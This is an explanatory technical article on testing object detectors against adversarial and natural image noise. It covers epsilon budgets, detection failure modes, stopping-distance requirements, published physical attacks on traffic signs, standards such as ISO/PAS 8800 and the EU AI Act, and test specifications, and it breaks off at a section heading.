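# Robustness testing of object detectors under graded adversarial noise: finding the epsilon at which detections begin to fail

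## What an object detector does and what epsilon measures

An object detector is a program that takes a digital image and lists the objects in it. For each object, it gives a class (such as "pedestrian" or "car"), a bounding box (a rectangle around the object), and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Self-driving cars, robots, surveillance cameras and medical imaging systems use detectors. Nearly all current detectors are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers fit the parameters by running the program on images that people have already labelled.

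Detectors built this way do well on ordinary images but can fail on images that differ from them by amounts no person would notice. Robustness testing measures how large the difference must be to cause failure. The tester adds a low level of noise to an image, runs the detector, and repeats this at higher levels, recording where the detector starts to miss objects or detect them incorrectly. The noise level is called epsilon (ε).

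### From image to boxes

A computer stores a colour image as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers, one for red, one for green and one for blue. In the common 8-bit format, these are whole numbers from 0 to 255, and one step on that scale is called a grey level. A 640 × 640 pixel image, a usual input for the YOLO ("You Only Look Once") family of detectors, holds 640 × 640 × 3 = 1,228,800 such numbers.

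The network turns these into candidate boxes. *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline* (Liu, Chi and colleagues, 2026) describes a candidate as a row of numbers: the box's centre, its width and height, a confidence score, and a probability for each class. The class with the highest probability becomes the label. Some versions have no separate confidence score and use the best class score instead. There are far more candidates than objects. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure of 8,400 per image for the dense output of YOLO26, a current member of the family. Most candidates lie over empty road or sky and score close to zero, while several cluster around each real object.

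Suppose a street scene contains one pedestrian and one parked car, and that four candidate boxes matter: three pedestrian boxes on the same person, with scores of 0.91, 0.84 and 0.12, and a car box with a score of 0.77. The confidence threshold, here 0.25, removes the box at 0.12. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) then removes duplicates. It keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every other box of the same class that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and repeats with the highest-scoring box that remains. Here it deletes the pedestrian box at 0.84 but keeps the car box because it belongs to another class, leaving two boxes in the final output.

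Transformer-based detectors such as DETR predict a set of objects directly and skip NMS, as Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*. YOLO26 has two outputs. The default gives at most 300 boxes without NMS, while the dense output needs NMS but is usually slightly more accurate. Jocher and colleagues add that some deployment formats fall back to the dense output automatically. A tester therefore has to check which output the deployed copy uses, since noise that defeats one may not defeat the other.

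### Overlap, precision and recall

An evaluator decides whether a detection is right by comparing it with a box that a human annotator drew. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that don't overlap to 1 for identical boxes.

If an annotated box is 100 by 100 pixels and a detected box of the same size sits 33 pixels too far to the right, the two overlap in an area of 67 × 100 = 6,700 square pixels. Together they cover 10,000 + 10,000 − 6,700 = 13,300 square pixels. The IoU is therefore 6,700 / 13,300 = 0.504, and the detection passes the usual limit of 0.5. At 34 pixels, the IoU is 6,600 / 13,400 = 0.493, and the detection fails, although the extra pixel has no practical importance. Any count of failures involves a sharp cutoff like this, and its position depends on the chosen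 IoU limit.

Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of the real objects it finds. If a set of images contains ten pedestrians and the detector returns eight pedestrian boxes, six of them correct, precision is 6/8 = 0.75 and recall is 6/10 = 0.6. A lower confidence threshold keeps more boxes, which tends to raise recall and lower precision.

Mean average precision (mAP) summarizes that trade-off in one number. For each class, the evaluator ranks all detections by score, adds them one at a time from the top, and tracks precision as recall grows. On COCO, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the evaluator then takes the precision at 101 evenly spaced levels of recall and averages over recall levels, classes and IoU limits. *Probabilistic Object Detection* (2018) describes this procedure in full. COCO uses ten IoU limits, from 0.5 to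 0.95, while the older PASCAL VOC benchmark uses only 0.5, as *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (2018) notes. An mAP score is therefore hard to interpret without its IoU limits, and a detector that scores in the 50s on COCO may be better than one that scores in the 70s on VOC.

Average precision is also poorly suited to finding an epsilon threshold because it sweeps over all confidence thresholds, whereas a detector in service runs at one, and it doesn't show which one to use. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) makes the wider point that such scores are meant for comparing algorithms and give limited information about how well a particular configuration performs. A curve of mAP against epsilon (a degradation curve) shows general decline fairly well, but checking whether the detector found a particular pedestrian requires a criterion for single objects. A detection failure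 occurs when no output box has the right class, enough confidence and enough IoU with the object.

### Perturbations, norms and epsilon

A perturbation is a list of amounts, one for each number in the image, that someone or something adds to it. If x is the original image and δ the perturbation, the detector receives

x′ = x + δ.

A norm boils the whole list down to a single size. Two are in common use:

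- the maximum-change norm, ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|, which is the largest change to any one number;
- the Euclidean norm, ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σ δᵢ²), which adds up the squares of all the changes and takes the root.

If the three numbers in an "image" change by 3, −4 and 0, the maximum change is 4 and the Euclidean norm is √(9 + 16) = 5. Epsilon, also called the perturbation budget, is the limit that a test places on the chosen norm, so the test allows every perturbation δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

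The same epsilon can describe very different tests, depending on the norm and the pixel scale. Under the maximum-change norm, ε = 4 grey levels lets each of the 1,228,800 numbers in a YOLO input change by up to 4 in either direction. Under the Euclidean norm, changing one number by 4, or four numbers by 2 each, already reaches the limit. Converting between the norms depends on the size of the image. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) used an epsilon of 0.007, which was the smallest step of an 8-bit image after the network's rescaling. That step is 1/255, or about 0.0039, on a scale from 0 to 1, and it is 1 on the original scale from 0 to 255. Stating epsilon in grey levels avoids confusion about the scale.

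Published papers do not always use epsilon as defined above. Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, compared several methods and found that one uses epsilon to limit the change in the finished image, which is the budget defined above, while another uses it to limit the change at each step of a long computation. A third, with epsilon set to 5, produced changes of 7.

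Epsilon measures the size of a change under a stated rule, not how visible the change is. In the same benchmark, the method with the smallest maximum change, 7 grey levels, scored 0.19 on LPIPS, a measure of perceptual difference on which higher means more visible. Another method with a budget of 10 grey levels scored 0.11. Judging how noticeable or how likely a change is requires separate evidence.

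### Intended and unintended noise

Intended noise is a perturbation that someone computes to make the detector fail, and the procedure that computes it is an attack. Unintended noise is noise that nobody designed, such as sensor noise, blur, compression and fog. The two can have very different effects at the same epsilon, and Goodfellow and colleagues gave a simple reason for this.

If a score is a weighted sum of n pixel values, an attacker who knows the weights can change each value by ε in whichever direction lowers the score. These changes add up, so the score falls by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel. Their expected total is zero, and the typical total grows only with the square root of n. For 1,228,800 values of equal weight, the attacker's changes move the score about 1,100 times as far as random ones. Goodfellow and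 colleagues argued that real networks, though not weighted sums, behave enough like them for the effect to carry over.

In *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017) computed perturbations against Faster R-CNN, a detector that first proposes regions and then classifies them. The typical change was under half a grey level per pixel, yet the mAP of one version fell from 72.07 to 3.36. When they shuffled the rows and columns of the same perturbations, which kept the values but scrambled the pattern, mAP returned to 71.97, so the damage came from the arrangement of the changes. This result does not show that detectors are safe from unintended noise, because fog or a dirty lens can change pixel values by far more than half a grey level, and in patterns less random than a shuffle.

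How well an attack works depends heavily on what the attacker knows. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a white-box attack as one where the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the model's architecture and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals and can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. Grey-box attacks fall between the two. White-box access is a strong assumption about a real adversary, but NIST gives the main reason for making it, which is to test against the worst case.

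Winter and colleagues measured how much a white-box attack depends on access to the model it targets. Their attack cut the mAP of YOLOv3, an older one-stage detector, from 78.72 to 1.88. When they fed the same attack's images to a different implementation of YOLOv3, mAP fell only from 75.84 to 59.47. The attack had been fitted to the first implementation, so the second was not necessarily more robust.

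### Ways to fail

An image classifier is either right or wrong about its one label. A detector's output can go wrong in at least five ways.

| Failure | What the output shows | Detection failure? |
|---|---|---|
| Vanished object | No box on the object survives | Yes |
| Mislabelled object | A well-placed box with the wrong class | Yes; the wrong label also goes into a separate count |
| Displaced object | The right class, but IoU below the limit | Yes |
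| Invented object | A box where there is no object | No; it is a false detection |
| Slowed processing | Possibly correct boxes, too late | No; only a clock reveals it |

The pipeline itself can displace a detection. Winter and colleagues describe an attack that raises the scores of badly placed candidates, so that NMS keeps them and deletes the well-placed ones.

Slowing attacks also exploit NMS. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that in common implementations the work grows roughly with the square of the number of candidate boxes, so noise that creates many phantom boxes can delay the whole system. For a vehicle, detecting a pedestrian a second late can be as dangerous as missing the pedestrian. The genuine detections can survive intact, so monitoring only mAP or recall may not reveal the attack. Removing NMS does not necessarily solve the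 problem, because *TrackFlood* (2026) presents evidence that phantom boxes from NMS-free detectors can overload the tracker, the downstream program that follows objects from frame to frame.

mAP may also stay fairly high when a detector reports objects that aren't there. In Winter and colleagues' benchmark, Phantom Sponges, an attack that adds phantom boxes and tries to preserve the real ones, lowered YOLOv3's mAP by 16 percent, while an untargeted attack lowered it by 91 percent. A team that cares about phantom braking should count false detections directly.

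### One image, many thresholds

A classifier makes one decision per image, so a given image and norm have one smallest epsilon at which the label can flip, while a detector makes a decision about every candidate. When Xie and colleagues attacked Faster R-CNN, they had to loosen its filter on proposed regions so that it kept about 3,000 per image instead of about 300, because the network could still detect an object through a region that the attack had ignored.

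The street scene shows the same difficulty on a small scale. If noise pushes the pedestrian's best box from 0.91 to below the threshold, NMS no longer deletes the neighbouring box at 0.84, so the detector still reports the pedestrian. Xu, Wang and Lu (2026), in *Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?*, allow for this by judging success only on the final output. They count an attack on a person as successful when no remaining person box reaches an IoU of 0.5 with that person.

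Xu and colleagues also give each person in an image a separate margin, the logarithm of the box's score minus the logarithm of the confidence threshold. With a threshold of 0.25, a nearby pedestrian who scores 0.90 has a margin of 1.28, and a distant one who scores 0.30 has a margin of 0.18. Dividing the margin by how steeply it falls as the image changes gives a rough estimate of how much change would make the detection fail. If both margins fall equally steeply, the distant pedestrian would be lost after about one-seventh as much change. Xu and colleagues refine the estimate with a correction for curvature and use the smallest value among the people in an image for the whole image, since their attack succeeds once any one person goes undetected. They use the result to predict how much computation an attack will need, and do not offer it as a guaranteed safe distance.

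Each object in each image has an object threshold, the smallest epsilon at which it can be made to fail. Every perturbation allowed at 4 grey levels is also allowed at 8, so an object that can fail at 4 can also fail at 8. In a test set with thousands of objects, some thresholds may be below one grey level and others far higher. "The level at which detections begin to fail" could mean the lowest object threshold, which may belong to a half-hidden object that the detector barely found in the clean image. It could also mean the failure threshold, the epsilon at which failures across the whole set pass a limit that the team fixed in advance.

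Attacks can only give an upper bound on the epsilon at which a detection begins to fail. If a perturbation of 3 grey levels makes the detector miss a pedestrian it had detected, the threshold for that pedestrian is at most 3. When an attack fails at 3, the threshold remains unknown, because a better attack might have succeeded.

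## Deciding how much noise the detector must withstand

A test may show that a detector starts missing pedestrians at an epsilon of 3 grey levels. To judge whether that is good enough, the team needs a required level that it set separately, before testing. A team that sets the requirement afterwards may be tempted to choose whatever level the detector passed. The team starts with the harm that a missed object could cause and works from there to the required epsilon.

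### From a missed object to a run of missed frames

Missing a pedestrian in a single frame rarely hurts anyone. A car's camera takes perhaps 20 images a second, and the car's tracker bridges short gaps in detection, so the car keeps braking. A miss becomes dangerous when it lasts until the car no longer has room to stop.

A car travelling at speed v that brakes with constant deceleration a needs v²/2a metres to stop. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, simulated a driving system with two decelerations, 3.4 m/s² for normal braking and 6.0 m/s² for the hardest braking. They give these distances:

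| Speed | Travel per frame at 20 frames a second | Stopping distance at 3.4 m/s² | Stopping distance at 6.0 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 0.56 m | 18 m | 10 m |
| 30 mph | 0.67 m | 26 m | 15 m |
| 35 mph | 0.78 m | 36 m | 20 m |

Delays in processing and in the brakes increase the stopping distance. At 35 mph, half a second of delay adds about 8 metres. If the team requires the car to stop for a pedestrian from that speed without emergency braking, the system must detect the pedestrian at least 44 metres away.

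The team can use the tracker's settings to convert this distance into a number of frames. A typical tracker confirms an object after a set number of consecutive detections and drops it after a set number of consecutive misses. Wang and colleagues took values of 4 and 6 for these settings from Baidu Apollo, an industrial driving system. Six consecutive misses last 0.3 seconds, during which a car at 35 mph covers 4.7 metres. A setting from another research paper drops an object only after 40 misses, during which the car covers 31 metres. With Apollo's settings, the team could require four consecutive detections before the car comes within 44 metres of the object, and no run of six misses from then until the car stops.

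An average miss rate doesn't show whether a detector meets this requirement. If the detector missed half of all frames independently, it would miss all of any given six frames 1.6 percent of the time. In practice misses cluster, because glare or a dirty lens affects consecutive frames similarly. So the team has to measure runs of misses on video and can't calculate them from a miss rate on unrelated photographs.

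Distance also determines how large the object appears in the image. Its height in pixels is fH/D, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels, H the object's real height and D its distance. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a pedestrian 1.7 metres tall is 85 pixels high at 20 metres but only 39 at 44 metres. A test set of 85-pixel pedestrians would therefore not show whether the detector works at the longer distance. Wang and colleagues show that, at constant speed, the number of frames in which an object appears at size s is proportional to 1/s², so the object is small in most frames of an approach.

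They also argue that detections inside the minimum stopping distance hardly matter, since the car can no longer stop in time. This is correct for a stop line, but braking late for a pedestrian still lowers the impact speed, so the requirement should cover the near range too.

### How much the rest of the system absorbs

Wang and colleagues built their simulation to test whether published attacks on stop-sign detection would make a car break the law. They filmed printed, altered signs from 45 metres down to 4 metres and measured how often each of four detectors found them in each distance range. The simulator then dropped detections at the measured rates. The five combinations of attack and detector hid the sign in about 45 percent of frames on average, but the simulated car never crossed the stop line at 25, 30 or 35 mph.

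The distance bands explain this. At 30 mph the car needs about 15 metres to stop, and between 15 and 20 metres one of the detectors still found the altered sign in 90.4 percent of frames. At that rate, the chance that it misses the sign in all of six given frames is below one in a million.

Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to concentrate on the distances where a miss matters. The average violation rate across six combinations of detector and speed rose from zero to about 72 percent. For YOLOv5 at 35 mph, the car ran the stop sign in every trial, although the share of frames in which the attack hid the sign rose only from 41 to 62 percent. The overall failure rate that most detector tests report is therefore a poor guide to the hazard.

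The result also depended on how hard the car braked. With braking at 3.4 m/s², the original attack on YOLOv5 at 35 mph caused violations in 20 percent of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50 percent with those of Autoware.AI, another driving system. With braking at 6.0 m/s², it caused none with either. The simulation probably understates the danger in one respect, because it dropped each frame independently, while real misses come in longer streaks.

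Some production cars retain detections much longer than these trackers do. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, showed a road sign to four stationary car models for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four had retained the sign. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it, while an attack that invents a sign needs to succeed only once. With five independent moments and a 50 percent chance of success at each, hiding works about 3 percent of the time and inventing about 97 percent. A team whose system retains detections can therefore tolerate more missed frames but needs a stricter limit on false detections.

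These studies measure how often a system fails under particular attacks. Krish, Mata and colleagues (2024), in *Provable observation noise robustness for neural network control systems*, computed something stronger, the least sensor noise that can drive a system into an unsafe state. Their systems are neural controllers, which read a few numbers such as position and heading and choose one of a small set of actions. The method works as follows:

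1. From a given starting state, a verification program finds the smallest sensor error that would make the controller choose each possible action.
2. Each action leads to a new state, so the possible futures form a tree. The noise on a branch is the largest error needed at any step along it.
3. The search always extends the branch that needs the least noise, and ends when a branch reaches an unsafe state.

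By the time the search reaches the final branch, it has found that every branch needing less noise is safe, so the noise on the final branch is the minimum for that starting state, within the search's tolerance and time limit. If the search stops early, the noise level it has reached is a safe lower bound.

Krish and colleagues report failures with noise under 1 percent of each variable's range, but only two of their four systems failed at that level. The lowest noise levels that caused failures were 0.1 percent for a simulated lunar lander, 0.6 percent for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, 1.6 percent for a cart balancing a pole and 7.2 percent for an aircraft joining a formation. The percentages can also be misleading. The collision-avoidance system's distance input runs to 60,760 feet, so noise of 0.634 percent (the unrounded figure) is about 385 feet. Whether that is a small error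 depends on the aircraft's sensors.

The noise also had to persist to cause a failure. No failure in any of the four systems came from noise at a single time step, and most failures of the two aircraft systems needed noise at more than three-quarters of the steps. A required noise level should therefore include a duration as well as a size.

For the cart and pole, Krish and colleagues compared the proven minimum of 1.6 percent with three published attacks. The best attack first succeeded at 1.65 percent but did not succeed every time until 2.5 percent. The other two needed more than 10 percent, so a team relying on either of those two would have estimated a margin about six times the real one.

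This method does not carry over directly to a detector, whose input has more than a million numbers instead of a handful. It is more useful for the components that act on the detector's output, where it could show how wrong a reported position may be, and for how long, before the vehicle becomes unsafe. Keeping the vehicle safe may require a stricter overlap limit than the usual IoU of 0.5. Suppose the car estimates a pedestrian's distance from the height of the bounding box. A box with the right width but half the right height would make a pedestrian at 44 metres appear to be at 88, yet it can still have an IoU of 0.5.

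A test that uses a simulator can still measure only the detector rather than the whole system. In *A Compositional Simulation Framework for Testing Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Nader, Hatab and colleagues connected a speed-sign detector to CARLA, a driving simulator, and to a model of the car's motion. In their set-up, an attacker intercepts each image before it reaches the detector and adds computed noise. The simulated car can adjust its speed to the sign it detects, but they report precision and recall on still images, not how often the car drove too fast.

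On 803 real photographs, the simpler of two attacks left a recall of 0.19, measured against the detector's own output on the clean images. A version trained on simulator images kept a recall of 0.86 on 304 such images under the same kind of attack. The two detectors had different training data, so the type of image may not be the only cause of the gap, but the gap is a reason not to set a noise level from simulator images alone. The results also don't provide an epsilon, because Nader and colleagues do not state the one they used in the test. Their formula multiplies the computed direction of change by epsilon instead of using epsilon to limit the change, so the values of 0 to 5 that they used in training are not grey levels.

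They also tested a denoiser, a second network that cleans the image before detection. It raised recall on the real photographs from 0.19 to 0.72, but it lengthened processing from 0.044 to 0.146 seconds per image. At 35 mph, the car travels another 1.6 metres during the extra time, which the team has to add to the stopping distance.

### Setting a level for unintended noise

The required level for unintended noise comes from measurements of the camera and of the conditions in which the system is permitted to operate, which engineers call the operational design domain. The domain might include night driving and moderate rain but exclude dense fog. The detector must withstand the noise that occurs within it. A separate requirement is that the system detect when it is outside the domain and slow down or hand over control.

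To measure sensor noise, the team can photograph a fixed scene many times and calculate how much each pixel value varies. Suppose the standard deviation is 2 grey levels in daylight and 6 at night, when the camera amplifies a weak signal. If the car may drive at night, the detector must withstand noise of at least 6 grey levels, plus a margin for heat, ageing and differences between cameras. The team needs to measure blur, compression and dirt on the lens separately.

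Converting these measurements into a maximum-change budget would be a mistake. With normally distributed noise of standard deviation 2, the largest change among the 1,228,800 values of a YOLO input will be about 10 grey levels. A budget of 10 grey levels would cover that noise, but it would also allow adversarial noise of the same size, and a detector could fail badly on that while handling the camera's real noise well. The level for unintended noise should therefore stay in the units of the disturbance, such as the standard deviation of sensor noise, the width of a blur or the visibility in fog. Published sets of synthetic corruptions come with severity grades, but the team can use a grade as a requirement only after matching it to its own camera and conditions.

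The team must also decide how many failures to accept at that noise level, which depends on how common the condition is. If 5 percent of encounters with pedestrians happen in the noisiest permitted conditions, and the system fails in one of every 1,000 of those, these conditions account for one failure per 20,000 encounters overall. Whether this is acceptable depends on what else could prevent an accident, such as a radar or an attentive driver.

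### Setting a level for intended noise

Noise added on purpose has no natural distribution to measure, so the team has to ask who could alter the image, at what point between the scene and the detector, and what would limit the size of the change.

| Point of access | Who could use it | What limits the change | What to require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | Anyone who can reach or imitate the object | Printing, changing distance and light, and what passers-by notice | Detection despite visible changes to part of the object, over a whole approach |
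| Lens | Someone who can touch the camera | The same blurred overlay appears in every frame | Detection despite a fixed overlay, or a warning that something blocks the view |
| Data link | Someone who has broken into the wiring, network or software | Only the checks made on the receiving side | A secure link first; an epsilon only if a check limits the size of the change |
| Stored file | Staff, suppliers or intruders who can edit files | What a reviewer or a file check would catch | An epsilon as large as the changes that would escape notice |

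Epsilon is best suited to describing attacks that alter a stored image file. Suppose a hospital uses a detector to mark possible tumours in archived scans, which a radiologist also checks. An intruder who wants to hide a tumour has to keep the change faint enough for the radiologist to miss. The hospital could add adversarial noise at several levels to a sample of scans and find the level at which radiologists reliably notice it. If that is 8 grey levels, the hospital could require a failure threshold of at least 8, with lost detections limited to 1 percent of the tumours that the detector finds in the clean scans. A digital signature on each file might be cheaper, and would also expose larger changes.

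An attacker with full control of a car's data link, by contrast, has no reason to keep the change below 8 grey levels and could replace the whole image, so no amount of robustness in the detector would help. An epsilon requirement makes sense there only if another component compares the images with others, such as those from a second camera, and rejects large differences.

A small-norm budget describes almost nothing that an attacker would do to change the physical scene. In *ShapeShifter*, Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) assumed a white-box attacker who cannot alter the camera's pixel values. They used visible changes because they judged that the usual faint ones would probably not survive printing and photography. A requirement for this kind of access has to state which part of the object may change, and over what range of distances, angles and lighting.

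### Do small changes belong in a safety requirement?

Researchers have disagreed since at least 2017 about whether computed noise matters to a moving vehicle. In *No Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (2017), Lu, Sibai, Fabry and Forsyth reported that altered stop signs printed on paper failed to fool detectors consistently across distances and angles. They make a good argument. A passing car's camera captures a sign dozens of times, at a different size and angle each time, and a pattern has to work in nearly all of those views to fool the detector. In a later paper, three of the four produced a sign that Faster R-CNN missed, but only by using what they called extreme patterns.

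Two replies followed in 2018. In one, *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues computed changes that allowed for different sizes, positions and perspectives. Outdoors, YOLOv2 failed to recognize a stop sign in 72.5 percent of video frames when an altered poster covered it, and in 63.5 percent when it had stickers on it. The poster also fooled Faster R-CNN in 40.2 percent of outdoor frames, although it was not designed for that detector. These tests reached only about 30 feet (9 metres), less than a car's stopping distance at 25 mph even with hard braking.

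Chen and colleagues ran drive-by tests that started about 200 feet (60 metres) away, with an ordinary stop sign beside the altered one as a control. Faster R-CNN found the ordinary sign in every frame. It recognized one altered sign in 1 of 405 frames, and two others in none of their 445 and 367 frames. These results disproved the claim that distance and angle alone protect a detector. However, the car drove at only 5 to 15 mph, the recordings came from a phone, and no vehicle acted on the detections.

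The changes to the signs were also plainly visible. Chen and colleagues tried weaker versions in an indoor test of 15 photographs each. The strong versions prevented a correct detection in 73 to 93 percent of the photographs and the weak ones in 13 to 53 percent, so they did not test the weak ones on the road. The strong patterns had mixed results against other detectors. One pattern, designed only to stop the sign being recognized, failed almost completely, since each of the seven other detectors still found the sign in at least 12 of the 15 photographs.

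Tests on real cars have given mixed results. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled a commercial car's recognition system in real driving, without access to its internals. The 2024 study by Wang and colleagues tried three published attacks on four recent production models, in 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and the model used to compute the attack. Twenty-eight combinations never worked, and the other two, both against the stop-sign function of a single car, worked in all three attempts. The overall success rate was 6.7 percent, compared with an average of 51.6 percent in the original papers' tests on detectors that the attacks had not targeted.

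Wang and colleagues suggest that the cars' memory for signs explains part of the difference. When they took memory into account, some attacks with reported success rates of about 50 to 90 percent succeeded at most 6.6 percent of the time, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the detector. But the car that failed was one of the three with such a memory, so memory alone isn't enough to protect a car. The tests also took place at 5 mph in sunshine, with three attempts per combination, which is too few to show that a rate is near zero.

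Pedestrians look more vulnerable than stop signs. In the 2023 simulation, an unmodified published pattern printed on a T-shirt led to collisions in about 47 percent of runs. That rose to about 82 percent after Wang and colleagues adapted the pattern to the distances that matter. The sceptics' reassurance about stop signs can't be assumed to hold for other objects without testing them.

The physical attacks that worked used changes that a person could see, so they do not show that a budget of 4 or 8 grey levels describes a danger on the street. The sceptics have the better argument on this point. There are still two good reasons to test with small changes. First, some attackers can access the pixels directly, as in the hospital example. Second, if an object disappears after a change of half a grey level, the detector barely found it in the first place, and the team may want to know that whatever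 the cause. This second reason supports measuring the threshold and investigating low values, but it does not establish what the threshold must be.

A safety requirement should include a small-norm epsilon only where someone could alter pixels and something else limits the size of the change. In other cases, the requirement should cover visible changes and measured disturbances instead, though epsilon is still useful for comparing versions of a detector.

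### What standards and law ask for

A team is unlikely to find a required noise level it can copy from a standard. The two published parts of ISO/IEC 24029, the international series on the robustness of neural networks, deal with methods. Part 1, ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021), is a technical report that gives background on existing ways to assess robustness. Part 2, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), is a full standard on formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that a property holds.

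Part 2 sets out criteria for several properties, including stability and sensitivity, and covers measuring a perturbation's impact during validation. The user supplies the requirement and a mathematical model of the system, then runs a method that gives a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. ISO/IEC also distinguishes demonstrating robustness, for which statistics can be enough, from proving it, which takes formal analysis. A single epsilon would make little sense in a standard that covers all types of neural networks and several types of data.

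For road vehicles, the closest document is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). It addresses the risk that shortcomings in an AI component's output will make the whole vehicle behave unsafely, which follows the same direction as reasoning from missed frames to stopping distance. The final draft that ISO circulated in August 2024 has a chapter on deriving safety requirements, with sections on limiting faulty outputs and on metrics and the design of thresholds. ISO says the document focuses on machine learning in general, not on the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks. It is a Publicly Available Specification, a step short of a full international standard, and ISO already lists it for revision.

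ISO 21448 (2022), on the safety of the intended functionality, covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design is inadequate for the situation, such as a camera that cannot pick out a pedestrian against low sun. This includes unintended noise. The standard excludes cybersecurity threats, which ISO/SAE 21434 covers for road vehicles. A car maker may therefore have one team setting the level of fog the detector must withstand and another assessing deliberately altered signs, and both need to use the same definition of a detection failure.

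Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifetime. Where appropriate, providers must address attacks that use adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model err. The article sets no epsilon but requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Under the Act's original timetable, the requirements for high-risk systems were to apply from 2 August 2026 for listed uses such as some biometric systems, and from 2 August 2027 for safety components of regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, so a team needs to check the date in the current consolidated text.

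Article 15 does not apply directly to most cars and aircraft, which are covered by their own type-approval and aviation laws. The Act requires EU legislators to take its high-risk requirements into account when they add rules on AI under those laws. In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning in 2024. Under this guidance, applicants should verify that a trained model is stable and remains robust in adverse conditions, but the size of the disturbance is also left to them.

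The team therefore has to set the number itself and record where it came from. For the pedestrian at 35 mph, the requirement could read: "With sensor noise of standard deviation up to 6 grey levels, the detector finds the pedestrian in four consecutive frames before the car is 44 metres away, and from then until the car stops never misses six frames in a row, in at least 999 of 1,000 approaches." A reviewer can check the source of each figure. The 44 metres comes from the speed, the brakes and the delay, the frame counts come from the tracker, and the 6 grey levels come from the camera's noise at night. The requirement changes if the manufacturer fits a different tracker or raises the speed limit, even if the detector stays the same.

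## Writing the test specification

A requirement fixes a noise level and a limit on failures, but two teams can still test the same detector against it and reach different answers. One may add the noise to the stored photograph, the other to the resized copy inside the software. One may count a pedestrian who scores 0.2 as found, while the other may not. The test specification settles these choices before the first run. For the hospital whose detector marks tumours in archived scans, it could read as follows, with invented values:

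| Choice | Entry |
|---|---|
| Norm | Maximum change to any one pixel value |
| Pixel scale | Grey levels, 0 to 255 |
| Image resolution | The scan as stored, 1024 × 1024 |
| Point of insertion | The stored 8-bit file, before the detector resizes it |
| Test levels | 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 grey levels |
| Failure criterion | No tumour box with a confidence of at least 0.25 and an IoU of at least 0.5 with the annotated tumour |
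| Sample of objects | Every annotated tumour in a fixed set of scans that the detector finds at level 0 |

A specification for unintended noise needs the same entries, except that it replaces the norm and the grey levels with the unit of the disturbance, such as the width of a blur.

### What epsilon limits

Published attacks use epsilon for different quantities, so a team can't simply copy a value from a paper. Winter and colleagues, at the French research institute CEA List, ran four attacks on the same photographs and measured the change in the finished images. Epsilon limits the total change in EBAD and each step in CAA, and it controls the Euclidean norm in Phantom Sponges. EBAD and CAA make a detector mislabel objects, while the fourth attack, OSFD, tries to cause any kind of error.

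| Attack and its epsilon | Measured maximum change (grey levels) | Measured Euclidean norm (0–255 scale) | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBAD, 10 | 10 | 4,224 | 0.11 |
| CAA, 10 | 43.5 | 4,797 | 0.13 |
| OSFD, 5 (average of two versions) | 7 | 7,982 | 0.19 |
| Phantom Sponges, 70 | 90.0 | 9,746 | 0.23 |
| CAA, 30 | 56.1 | 9,464 | 0.31 |
| EBAD, 30 | 30 | 12,339 | 0.40 |

An epsilon of 10 meant a maximum change of 10 grey levels in one attack and a maximum averaging 43.5 in another. No fixed factor converts one into the other, because tripling CAA's epsilon raised its maximum change by less than a third, and at the lower epsilon the maximum had a standard deviation of 18 grey levels across images.

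The specification should define epsilon as the most that any pixel value in the finished image may differ from the original. The tester can check this limit by subtracting the original image from the finished one and recording the largest absolute difference.

The same check shows when an attack uses too little of its budget. HEART's *DoD Tutorial*, a guide to a US defence test tool, sets epsilon to 0.03 and the step size to 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, but runs the attack for only one step. That step can use only 2.55 grey levels of the 7.65 budget. The shortfall is harmless in a demonstration, but a test report that gave the result as performance at 7.65 grey levels would overstate the detector's robustness. The code also doesn't set a norm for the attack itself, so readers have to look up the default to learn what the 0.03 limits.

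A mistake about the pixel scale can make epsilon far too large or far too small. The instructions in HEART's *Projected Gradient Descent* are to specify pixels from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 255, to match the data. If a tester enters 8, meaning grey levels, for images on the 0-to-1 scale, the attack may replace the whole image. An epsilon of 0.03 allows hardly any change to images on the 0-to-255 scale.

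### Converting between norms

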